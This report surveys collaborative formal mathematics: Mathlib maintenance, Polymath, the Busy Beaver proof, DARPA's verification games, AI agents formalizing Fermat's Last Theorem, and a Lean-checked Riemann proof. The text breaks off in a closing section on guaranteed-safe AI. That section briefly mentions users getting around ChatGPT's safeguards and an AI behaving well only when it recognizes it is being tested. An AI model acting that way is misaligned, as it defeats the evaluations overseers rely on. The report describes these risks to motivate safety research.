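Unlike a journal proof, a formal proof needs maintenance, because it can stop compiling whenever the library or the proof assistant changes. When Mathlib's contributors rename a theorem, they usually keep the old name working for several months, with a warning that gives the new name. Other changes require people to repair proofs. A project that falls too far behind these changes may never be able to contribute its results to Mathlib.

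The largest repair was Mathlib's move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which is effectively a different language. A program translated what it could, and volunteers then converted about a million lines in ten months. They left more than 5,000 notes marking workarounds. About 1,500 remained in August 2025, two years after the move was complete.

Formalization saves referees the work of checking each step but creates continuing work for maintainers. A project can avoid most of that work for a single theorem by keeping the proof with the versions of Lean and Mathlib that accepted it, but others then can't easily combine the result with newer work.

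### Contributions written with AI

Mathlib allows contributors to use AI. They must say which tools they used and how, understand everything the AI wrote, and be able to vouch for all the code they submit. The Lean community says it requires disclosure because AI tools make different mistakes from people, and a reviewer who knows the source can look for the relevant kinds of mistakes. Its guide adds that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell far short of Mathlib's standards. When someone submits such code without learning Lean, the maintainers spend more effort on it than the contribution is worth.

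AI might also help with reviewing. Xie and her colleagues gave AI agents old versions of pull requests, all of which compiled, and asked whether each was ready to merge. The agents could inspect the library, and in the fullest test they also had linter reports and the author's description, but they never saw the reviewers' comments. In that test OpenAI's Codex, running the model GPT-5.4, correctly judged 92 per cent of the versions that maintainers had accepted but only 12 per cent of those that were later revised or never merged. That made it not much more useful than an agent that approved everything, which would score 100 and 0 per cent. The test was somewhat harsh, because authors may have revised code that was already good enough, and newer agents may do better.

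Some people would rather keep AI-written mathematics in separate libraries. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* discusses a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin called "merely true", which would merge any proof from an approved account once it passed the automatic checks, without anyone reviewing its design. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the library would delete every file that no longer compiled, and AI agents would repair and restore what they could.

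Lean FRO is building a library called Tau Ceti with more control over quality. Mathematicians choose what it should cover, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge each pull request against published criteria. The MathlibPR results are a reason for caution about the AI reviews, although the agents in MathlibPR were judging against Mathlib's standards, not Tau Ceti's.

Both plans keep large numbers of submissions from reaching Mathlib's reviewers. But anyone who wants to use a result from one of these libraries in Mathlib would still have to bring it up to Mathlib's standards, so part of the reviewing is only postponed.

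### Authorship and recognition

Contributors to the Equational Theories Project could register as participants or co-authors by submitting a pull request that listed what they had done. The resulting file, rather than the paper, became the main record of who did what. The paper lists 34 authors alphabetically, although more than fifty people contributed. Many journals ask authors to describe their contributions using CRediT, a standard list of fourteen roles that includes software, validation and project administration.

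Mathematicians traditionally share responsibility for everything in a paper they sign, and the European Mathematical Society's code of practice makes this explicit. No author could check all of dozens of people's proofs of about 600,000 implications and non-implications. Lean's checks make it more reasonable for authors to sign anyway, but they remain responsible for the definitions, the explanations and the programs that Lean did not check.

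The choice of journal also affects what contributors gain. When Tao suggested the new *Annals of Formalized Mathematics*, Srinivas replied that an established journal would help most junior academics more. Unlike a professor, someone applying for a first permanent job may need to publish in a journal that the hiring committee recognizes.

Maintainers can receive authorship when a project ends in a paper. Tao credited Srinivas, Pietro Monticone and Joachim Breitner with running much of the Equational Theories Project, and all three are listed as authors on its paper. Mathlib has no final paper that could name its reviewers, and the 2020 paper that researchers usually cite for the library gives its author as "the mathlib community". Baanen and colleagues compare the reviewers to journal referees, whose work usually earns little credit in academic hiring. Most maintainers also have teaching,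 administrative or supervision duties, so improving other people's definitions takes time away from work that their employers are more likely to reward.

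## Mass collaborations with no proof assistant or a late one

The Equational Theories Project had Lean, but it also had a famous organizer, Terence Tao, and a problem that splits into millions of small questions. Tao had suggested an early version on social media in 2023, but according to the slides of *The Equational Theories Project*, nobody offered to work on it, though some people found it interesting. Lean was available then too, so the proof assistant alone can't explain why more than fifty people joined a year later.

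Other mass collaborations help separate the causes. The Polymath projects had no proof assistant, and the Busy Beaver Challenge did most of its work before anyone had a complete formal proof. A US government programme that turned software verification into video games checked players' solutions automatically from the start, but still struggled.

### Polymath: mathematics in blog comments

In 2009 Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible and invited anyone to help him find out. The first problem was to find an elementary proof of a case of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. According to the theorem, if you fill a fixed share of the cells in a many-dimensional version of tic-tac-toe, you always complete a line when the board has enough dimensions.

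Participants worked in the comments on Gowers's and Tao's blogs. According to *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012), the rules discouraged them from working alone for long without reporting progress. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) adds that the guidelines favoured exchanging informal ideas quickly over working in parallel on separate tasks. PFR's volunteers did work in parallel, since each could take a lemma and prove it alone.

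Fifteen more Polymath projects followed. In *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021) counted six that led to a peer-reviewed paper and analysed every post from five of them.

| Project | Subject | People | Posts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | Density Hales–Jewett theorem | 118 | 1,867 | February–July 2009 |
| Polymath4 | A reliable method for finding large primes | 63 | 545 | July 2009–July 2010 |
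| Polymath5 | Erdős discrepancy problem | 107 | 2,586 | December 2009–September 2012 |
| Polymath8 | Gaps between primes | 199 | 3,363 | June 2013–August 2014 |
| Polymath15 | A constant linked to the Riemann Hypothesis | 57 | 1,021 | January 2018–April 2019 |

Polymath8 was a clear success. Yitang Zhang had just proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The participants lowered this bound to 246, partly by using a new method developed by James Maynard. Anyone could see their progress, and a small improvement in one step of the argument immediately lowered the bound.

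Polymath5 stalled on a problem about endless sequences of +1s and −1s. Given such a sequence, you choose a whole number *d* and add up every *d*-th term, stopping wherever you like. The problem is whether you can always make the total as far from zero as you want. Tao proved in 2015 that you can, using a simplification that the Polymath5 participants had found.

Polymath5 had nearly as many people as Polymath1 and 719 more posts, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the difference. A proof assistant would not have helped much, because the participants had no proof to check. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) reports that several other projects also stalled after promising starts, when the obstacles looked insurmountable and too few people were still paying attention.

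### Twenty people and a large audience

In four of the five projects, the most active tenth of the participants wrote about 80 per cent of the posts. In Polymath8, about twenty people wrote some 2,700 posts. In Polymath4, the most active fifth wrote about 80 per cent. Active participants replied to each other more often than chance would predict, and so did occasional participants.

The occasional participants may still have mattered. Gargiulo and colleagues found that core members wrote more per day in projects with more occasional contributors. With only five projects, it is hard to tell whether the occasional contributors encouraged the core or an exciting problem attracted both. They also found single posts by occasional participants that seemed to send the discussion in a new direction. To identify these, they looked for posts whose mathematical terms differed from those in earlier posts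 and resembled those in later ones. This method detects a change of subject but does not show whether the change was useful.

In a Polymath project, somebody had to read all the comments, notice the mistakes and combine the good ideas. Polymath8 produced about eight posts a day, which a few dedicated people could manage. At that rate, reading Carlini's 54,000 computer-generated proofs would have taken them more than eighteen years. *The Equational Theories Project* says that the Polymath model could not have handled 22 million questions because it depended on human moderators.

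A crowd without a proof assistant can check one important proof. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar claimed to have proved that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The claim attracted an unusually large number of mathematicians and computer scientists, who examined the argument together on the Polymath wiki and agreed that its errors were probably beyond repair.

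### The fifth Busy Beaver number

A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer. It has an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states. Each instruction applies to one combination of state and symbol, and gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine halts when it reaches a combination that has no instruction.

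BB(5) is the largest number of steps that a five-state Turing machine can take before it halts, starting on a tape of zeros. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the record meant showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had determined BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5).

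Two people had tried to determine the fifth Busy Beaver value before the Busy Beaver Challenge began, but others couldn't check their work. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes Georgi Georgiev's 2003 program, which left 43 machines undecided but consisted of some 6,000 lines of undocumented code. In 2008 Joachim Hertel claimed to have 100 machines left undecided. He had dealt with 900 others by hand but apparently never released those proofs or his program.

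### From 16.7 trillion machines to thirteen

A five-state machine has ten instructions with 21 possibilities for each, which gives about 16.7 trillion machines. Most of them are redundant. For example, a machine whose first instruction is to write 0, move right and stay in the same state will repeat that instruction forever. Its other nine instructions never run, so one case covers about 794 billion machines. The project reduced the list to 181,385,789 machines by choosing an instruction only when a machine needed it and by ignoring mirror images and renamed states.

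Volunteers then wrote deciders, programs that examine a machine and return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". The final proof settled the machines as follows.

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine for a while and looking for a loop | 175,373,810 |
| The most productive of the other deciders | 6,005,142 |
| Three further deciders | 6,617 |
| Running the machine until it halts | 183 |
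| Reducing the machine to one already settled | 24 |
| An individual proof | 13 |

Every decider except the search for loops looks for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. For example, suppose a machine halts only if it reads a 1 in state C. If a decider can show that the machine always reads a 0 in state C, the machine runs forever.

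No decider could settle thirteen of the machines. One of them eventually enters a loop, but only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine one step at a time.

### Two years of cross-checking and a formal proof

Tristan Stérin opened the project's website in March 2022 with a database of 88,664,064 machines, each still needing a proof that it never halts. Contributors could look up any machine, see a picture of its behaviour and watch the number of undecided machines fall.

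The project accepted a decider only after a second contributor had independently reimplemented it and got the same results, and someone had proved in ordinary prose that the method was correct. Checking each decider this way took a lot of work, but a single decider could settle millions of machines. Human checking was therefore practical, which it would not have been if every machine had needed its own proof.

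About 400 people had exchanged 135,000 messages on the project's chat server by 2025. Most contributors had no academic post and were students or worked in software, and some of the most important remain anonymous. Contributors could use any programming language. Many newcomers found the discussion overwhelming, and the project needed research maintainers to keep track of what was known.

When the project began, its members saw using a proof assistant as a distant hope, but a few contributors began to verify deciders anyway. Maja Kądziołka used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and she and Jason Yuen supplied formal proofs for twelve of the thirteen difficult machines. In spring 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a Coq proof that covered all but 82 machines. A later version left one machine, and the next left none, proving that BB(5) is 47,176,870.

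Most members had thought a proof assistant would be too slow even to list all the machines. The proof by mxdys lists them and runs the deciders inside Coq, which at first took about 13 hours on an ordinary laptop. A reader who trusts Coq needs to examine only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions. Coq experts also made sure the proof didn't exploit a bug.

The proof made the database and the cross-checking rules obsolete, but it used almost everything the volunteers had discovered in the previous two years. It also contained new methods, and Blanchard and colleagues think that even an informal proof would have been much more complicated without them. The project might eventually have finished under its own rules, but readers would then have had to trust a large collection of programs in different languages and thirteen delicate arguments, one of which takes almost 7,000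 lines in Coq.

The success with BB(5) depended heavily on the choice of problem. Many of the same people are working on the next number in the series, BB(6), with better deciders and with Coq in use from early on, but about 1,214 machines remained undecided in 2025. One of them, which they call Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts only if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. This almost certainly never happens, but nobody knows how to prove it, and the question resembles the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture. Blanchard and colleagues consider it lucky that no five-state machine poses such a problem.

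### Software verification as a video game

The US defence research agency DARPA wanted more people who could prove that software is free of certain errors. Dean, Guarino and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned in Game Development for Crowdsourced Software Formal Verification*, cite an estimate of 4,000 such experts worldwide. They trace the idea of using games to discussions that began at a workshop in 2010. According to DARPA (2015), its Crowd Sourced Formal Verification programme put five free games online in December 2013. A second set followed in 2015.

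One of the later games, Paradox, came from the University of Washington. Suppose we want to prove that a program never sends untrusted text to a database. We have to label every variable in the program "trusted" or "untrusted". If the program copies *y* into *x* and *y* is untrusted, *x* must be untrusted. If the program sends *x* to the database, *x* must be trusted. In the game, each variable is a light or dark blue dot, and a red circle marks every rule that the current colours break. If a player removes all the red circles, the colouring amounts to a proof that the program is safe in this respect. Any remaining circles mark possible security holes for an expert to check.

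Players need no knowledge of verification, and the organizers don't have to trust them, because a computer can check the colours instantly. The hard part was finding useful work for people. Software can solve most puzzles small enough for a casual player by itself, so the designers never gave players a problem with only 50 variables. They gave them huge ones, in which the player selects a region and runs an automatic solver on it. In another game, Circuitbot, the team found that the levels covered too little of the program to be useful, and that no strategy for ordering the moves was much faster than brute force.

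Route Fifty (2015) reported DARPA's statement that players had produced hundreds of thousands of annotations. An annotation is a note about a program that helps a verification tool complete a proof, so this figure measures how much people played more than what they proved. According to Air Force Research Laboratory (2016), the University of Washington team used its games and improved verification tools to verify that Hadoop-common, part of a widely used system for processing large amounts of data, met certain constraints. Because the team used both, this result doesn't show how much the players contributed.

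Charles River Analytics ran the website until the programme closed, and its *Crowd Sourced Formal Verification* (2016) reports that the developers had struggled to make games that were both engaging and useful for verification. A contest with recognition as its prize had no significant effect on participation, whereas paying people through crowd-work sites worked better than relying on the games. One benefit DARPA hoped for, according to its own *Crowd Sourced Formal Verification*, was a permanent community of players. For the period after the programme, the company prepared a basic website that only linked to games hosted elsewhere. These disappointments may be why DARPA didn't continue, though the programme may simply have reached its planned end.

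### Testing the eight factors

*The Equational Theories Project* lists eight factors that seemed to help the project succeed. The other three cases meet them to different degrees.

| Factor | Polymath | Busy Beaver Challenge | DARPA's games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Clear in Polymath8, much less so in Polymath5 | Yes, the number of undecided machines | Within a level, but less so for a whole program |
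| Modularity | Low by design | High | High |
| Low prerequisites | No | Partly, since many tasks needed programming more than advanced mathematics | Yes |
| Varied difficulty | Little | Yes, from simple loops to thirteen individual proofs | Little, because software took the easy puzzles |
| Central platforms | Blogs and a wiki | Website, chat server and wiki | Website |
| Visualization | Little | Pictures of each machine's behaviour | Yes, the games themselves |
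| Ready-made tools | Few | Few, so volunteers wrote their own | Yes, automatic solvers |
| Openness to new methods | Yes | Yes, in any programming language | No, players could make only the moves that a game allowed |

All three projects had a central platform, so having one can't explain why their results differed. DARPA's games had the lowest prerequisites and the most elaborate visualization but achieved the least, while the Busy Beaver Challenge succeeded with few ready-made tools. A measurable goal, varied difficulty and openness to new methods fit the results better. In both the Busy Beaver Challenge and the Equational Theories Project, a volunteer with a good idea could write a program and settle thousands of cases at once, whereas a player of Paradox could only recolour dots.

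The eight factors leave out the volunteers' interest in the answer. People joined the Busy Beaver Challenge because they wanted to know BB(5). DARPA's players had no such interest in Hadoop, so the games had to be fun enough to keep them, though payment worked better.

Automatic checking isn't a separate factor either, although the paper mentions validation under central platforms. In his slides, Tao does include it among the features he had looked for in a problem. The comparison suggests that it determines how many contributions a project can accept, and from whom, but does little to ensure that there is useful work for strangers to do. A new research agenda seems suited to mass collaboration if it meets five conditions:

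1. People agree on a precise goal and can measure how much remains.
2. Somebody can divide the work into pieces that a volunteer can finish without understanding the rest.
3. Checking a contribution costs much less than producing it, whether a proof assistant does the checking or not.
4. The pieces range from easy to hard, and software can't already do all the ones within a volunteer's reach.
5. Volunteers care about the answer and are free to try their own methods.

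Polymath8 largely did without the second and third conditions, but it relied on about twenty committed people for most of the work. BB(6) meets most of the five conditions but may never be finished, so it also matters whether partial results would be worth having.

The evidence for these conditions comes from very few cases, most of them successes. Gargiulo and colleagues studied only projects that led to a publication. The eight factors come from people explaining their own success, and Tao presented his list of desirable features after the project had achieved its main goal. Failed projects rarely leave much of a record. Nobody answered Tao's suggestion in 2023, and we know this only because he tried again and it worked.

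## AI agents as contributors to formalization projects

Language models did little of the proving in the Equational Theories Project of 2024–2025. Older search programs found most of the proofs, and people worked out the hard counterexamples. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing code, with little supervision. In August 2026 a team of them formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Kevin Buzzard had five years of funding to lead a volunteer project that would formalize only part of a proof of the theorem.

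Autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language, has improved quickly. Lean FRO's timeline lists an Erdős problem resolved in October 2025 with a "vibe-coded" Lean proof, meaning that an AI system wrote the code from a person's description of what they wanted. Such a system can still translate a theorem wrongly and then prove the wrong version. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which only about 43 per cent of the proved statements were faithful to the originals.

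### Two projects on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the review, a referee's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed another year to repair it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor.

The proof starts by supposing that there is a solution for some prime exponent *p* of at least 5. That solution defines a curve, $y^2 = x(x - a^p)(x + b^p)$, known as the Frey curve. Wiles and Taylor showed that every curve of a certain kind, including this one, corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that a modular form of one particularly simple type must also exist. But there are no modular forms of that type, so there is no solution.

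Buzzard's project began in 2024 with £1 million from a British research council. He promised to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results that mathematicians already knew in the 1980s, which the project would initially assume. Its contributors follow a more modern proof than Wiles's and add general definitions and theorems to Mathlib as they go. The plan for the first phase alone is 86 pages long.

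Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic who also leads a group at Columbia University, wanted to see how far Claude could get with the same theorem. The successful run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026, and Anthropic announced the result on 4 September. Dozens of Claude agents wrote about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, and is about 13 million lines long. The only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. They also occasionally set priorities, as when Peng told the agents that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", referring to a construction the proof needed.

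### Why the first agents failed and how Prove2Me helped

Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress but soon lost track of each other's work and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia, adds that they repeated tasks other agents had already done. In the PFR project, thirty volunteers could read Tao's list of tasks and ask him questions, but nobody was keeping such a list for tens of thousands of theorems.

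The team then moved the agents to Prove2Me, an open platform that Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia. It keeps one dependency graph for the whole project, so an agent that has lost its place can look up which statements still need a proof.

Shared files had also slowed earlier teams of agents. When somebody edits a file in an ordinary Lean repository, Lean recompiles every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. With many agents at work, changes pile up waiting to be merged. Prove2Me stores each statement in its own file, separate from its proofs, and nobody can edit a statement once it is published. An agent only needs to download the statement it is trying to prove and the ones it plans to use.

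A proof on the platform may use theorems that nobody has proved yet. Chen and her colleagues call this a proof-sketch, and their example is a theorem that Hao Huang published in 2019. Take all the strings of *n* bits, and call two strings neighbours if they differ in exactly one place. Huang proved that if you choose more than half of the strings, at least one of them has √*n* or more neighbours among those you chose. The proof-sketch relies mainly on three lemmas about eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space:

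1. A certain matrix, with a row and a column for each string, has √*n* as half of its eigenvalues and −√*n* as the other half.
2. If you delete *k* rows and the matching columns from a symmetric matrix, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least as large as the original matrix's eigenvalue number *k* + 1, counting down from the largest.
3. Once you have deleted the rows and columns of the strings you didn't choose, the largest eigenvalue is no greater than the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen string has.

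When *n* is 4, there are 16 strings, so the matrix has eight eigenvalues equal to 2 and eight equal to −2. Choosing nine strings means deleting seven rows and columns. By the second lemma, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least the eighth largest original eigenvalue, which is 2. By the third lemma, some chosen string therefore has at least two chosen neighbours.

That deduction needs only the statements of the lemmas, so an agent can submit it first. Others can then prove the three lemmas without opening Huang's theorem. Once all three lemmas are proved, the platform automatically marks the theorem as proved.

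`sorry` gave earlier projects the same freedom, but changing a lemma there could break other people's files. On Prove2Me, if a statement turns out to be wrong, somebody has to publish a new one beside it. During the work on Huang's theorem, one agent built a proof-sketch on a lemma that left out a boundary case, and a second agent disproved the lemma. The first agent then published a corrected lemma, which completed that part of the proof.

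Every statement also has a description in ordinary language, and the platform instructs agents to search these descriptions before writing a new statement. Reuse can save a lot of time. On the tenth day of the Fermat run, an agent finished a step that another had estimated would take weeks. The agent needed a little over two hours, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.

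DAPLab concludes from the Fermat run that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. The run's success after the switch is some evidence for this, but DAPLab is praising its own members' platform. Chen and her colleagues are more cautious about the smaller projects on Prove2Me. They point out that better models arrived at the same time as the platform, and that separating the two effects would require running the same model with and without the platform.

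### False lemmas and the final check

Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and this caught several false statements early. But on the last morning, one agent reported that it had approved a false lemma based on a general argument. A second agent had found a counterexample by working through a specific case, before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

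Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements it uses, so "proved" on the platform does not mean anyone has checked the whole chain. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single Lean project the day after. A single build rules out errors such as two theorems relying on each other. Comparator and nanoda then accepted the result, and Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself.

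### What the agents took from people

The agents built on a lot of human work. Their proof uses Mathlib, its opening steps follow the blueprint of Buzzard's project, and 106 of its files are adapted from his project or from flt-regular, an earlier formalization by volunteers of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37. Buzzard explains in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the new argument works only for prime exponents of at least 17, so the proof needs the flt-regular result for the smaller ones.

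Earlier human work also complicates the comparison for sphere packing. People had been formalizing Viazovska's theorem in dimension 8 before Gauss, an AI system made by Math Inc., completed the formalization in February 2026. The five days usually quoted for that dimension don't include the time people had already spent on it.

Buzzard was delighted by the Fermat result, though he thought mathematicians learned essentially nothing about Fermat's theorem from it. He had already been 99.9 per cent sure the proof was right, and most number theorists were completely sure. For him the news was that AI systems could now formalize thousands of pages of research in less than two weeks. He hopes they will soon check new papers as they appear and expose old ones that assume results "known to the experts". He is particularly worried about the Langlands program, a large area of number theory where he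 suspects some published arguments are incomplete.

His own project continues, and he still owes his funders the additions to Mathlib and an interactive document for exploring the modern proof. He doubts Anthropic will write that document.

### Formalization on a consumer subscription

Few people can run dozens of agents on a company's internal model, but several smaller projects on Prove2Me needed only ordinary subscriptions, which cost about $200 a month per person. Chen and her colleagues compare four of these projects with a textbook that another research group formalized using its own agents.

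| Source of the mathematics | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook (the other group) | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000 |
| *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
| A paper on filling in missing entries of a matrix | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem in computer science | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization*, a textbook | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

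The table exaggerates the savings. The $100,000 is an estimate of per-token charges, while the other figures are flat monthly fees. The subjects also differ in difficulty, and the other group used an older model. Still, the projects show that a few people without a research budget can produce a textbook-sized formalization.

Anthropic reports a similar experiment with three personal subscriptions. In three days the agents formalized Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

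### A proof that nobody had written

Unlike the proofs of Fermat's theorem and of Viazovska's theorems, Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis did not exist on paper before it was formalized. In his announcement, which thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length, Alpöge says he found a simple setting in which two quite different ideas worked together and steered Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the steps he was missing. One was that a chain of transformations called theta lifts had to have length about √*X* for a sum of *X* terms. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge conceded in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

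Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

- Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Lean and Mathlib communities used the same four tests when they certified the proof. Two of the checkers they ran, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they never accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that he had only just finished con-leche, which he wrote in response to that summer's kernel bugs.

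The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed a more general version, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. According to Sutherland's log, the code for this version passed the same checks except for two that were still running when he last updated the page. Outsiders have therefore confirmed the result about as thoroughly as current tools allow.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to pay. Its president said the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times. The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026).

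On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a second proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo's draft is easier to learn from than 17 million lines of code, but much harder to trust.

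### Digesting a machine proof

Lean can verify that a theorem is true before anyone can explain why. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists both understanding and certainty among the things that proofs provide, and a proof like Alpöge's so far provides only certainty.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results announced the same day by how "digested" they were. Digesting a proof means finding its main ideas, simplifying the argument and explaining it so that other people can use it. A proof about idealized fluids was the most digested, because it had both a readable paper and Lean code. The second, about more realistic fluids, had a readable but incomplete proof. Alpöge's proof was the least digested, because it existed only in Lean. Michael Rubinstein of the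 University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft explanation of its methods, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof greatly.

AI systems can write explanations too, but Lean checks only the code. According to Torres, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen shows that the Lean proof OpenAI released with a result about fluids did not match the accompanying written proof. The theorem could be right even if the explanation is wrong, so somebody has to check the explanation by reading it.

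The Fermat proof needs digesting even though mathematicians understand the mathematics. About two weeks after the run, the team asked Claude what would keep the code out of Mathlib, and Anthropic published the answer. Claude reported that about two in five of the statements inside the proof files repeated another word for word, and that one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Most of the famous theorems were there only in the restricted form the argument needed, whereas Mathlib needs general versions. The team had also removed the comments, because the agents had mixed mathematics with bookkeeping in them. Updating from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 required individual repairs to nearly a fifth of the proof files. An AI model's account of its own work isn't independent evidence, but Buzzard also found the code unwieldy. It took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib on a machine with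 96 processor cores.

Claude suggested that people could use the files as a reference while they write better versions for Mathlib. Buzzard told Anthropic that such machine-written proofs are now robust enough to build on. The proofs can also stay outside Mathlib, for example in Lean Pool, which accepts finished formalizations by people or AI systems and keeps them working, although most are unrelated.

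### Choosing goals and checking definitions

On Prove2Me, a person called the captain proposes each project and chooses its main theorem and the lemmas that will serve as milestones. Agents can draft the Lean statements, but the captain has to confirm them one by one before the project opens. Nobody reviews the thousands of smaller lemmas that agents add later, since a bad one can't make the main theorem false.

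Captains don't need to know Lean, because a separate agent translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics for them to compare with the original source. This agent sees the Lean statement and its definitions but not the source. One such translation, of an Erdős problem about factorials, showed that the Lean statement also covered the case *n* = 0. The captain could still approve a wrong statement if the second agent misread the Lean code in the same way as the agent that wrote it, since the translation would then match the source. Somebody who can read Lean is a useful safeguard, particularly for unfamiliar definitions.

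Deciding what to check is also becoming a separate job. OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results in October 2026. According to Torres, when Buzzard published his four questions on 12 November, he noted that nobody had yet applied the last two to many of those results.

### Whether volunteers still matter

Chen and her colleagues think AI makes mass collaboration easier because people no longer need to know Lean or even the mathematics to contribute. Anyone with a subscription can set an agent to work on one of the 186 projects that DAPLab counted on Prove2Me. Leonardo de Moura told the Simons Foundation that a mathematician using Lean is almost like a program manager, who designs a project while people around the world fill in the holes. On Prove2Me, contributors supply agents to fill in the holes.

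It is less clear what a volunteer adds by paying for an agent. A company can run thousands of identical agents without recruiting anyone. The largest proofs have also come from one company, which used models that outsiders could not. Anthropic says that it and other laboratories now offer researchers free or discounted access, but the companies decide who gets it. Outsiders can still check proofs, which takes far less computing than producing them. Sutherland's instructions for con-leche call for about 50 GB of memory and a 64-thread computer, which can check the whole Riemann proof in under four minutes.

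Volunteers who choose their own goals can also formalize theorems that a company would have little reason to pursue. If an obscure theorem matters to only twenty people, one of them can propose it on Prove2Me and the rest can lend their agents. The platform's creators warn that this openness lets anyone submit worthless or malicious material. They suggest that contributors may eventually need reputations, which would bring back some of the personal trust that proof assistants had made unnecessary.

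Many people learned Lean by proving easy lemmas in projects like PFR. If agents prove such lemmas within minutes, beginners will have to practise on problems that no longer need solving. Buzzard founded his Xena Project to train undergraduates in formalization, and that training could become more important as the easy lemmas disappear. Projects still need reviewers who can spot a bad definition and check that an agent has proved the right theorem, and those reviewers have usually written a good deal of Lean.

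## Guaranteed-safe AI as a formalization project

The guaranteed-safe AI research agenda aims to prove that AI systems will behave safely, because tests alone can miss dangerous failures. Seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set it out in 2024. Proof assistants can check such proofs, and AI agents can now write very long ones. But a proof that a system is safe also depends on a formal description of the system's surroundings and a formal definition of safety, and no library like Mathlib contains agreed versions of either.

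### World model, specification and verifier

Testers can't try every input, so an attacker may later find one they missed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper also warns that an AI system could recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then.

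Their alternative has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that an unacceptable effect never happens or an upper limit on its probability. Nobody has to understand the AI system's internals if the verifier can check the system or its outputs.

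Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one does not correspond to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
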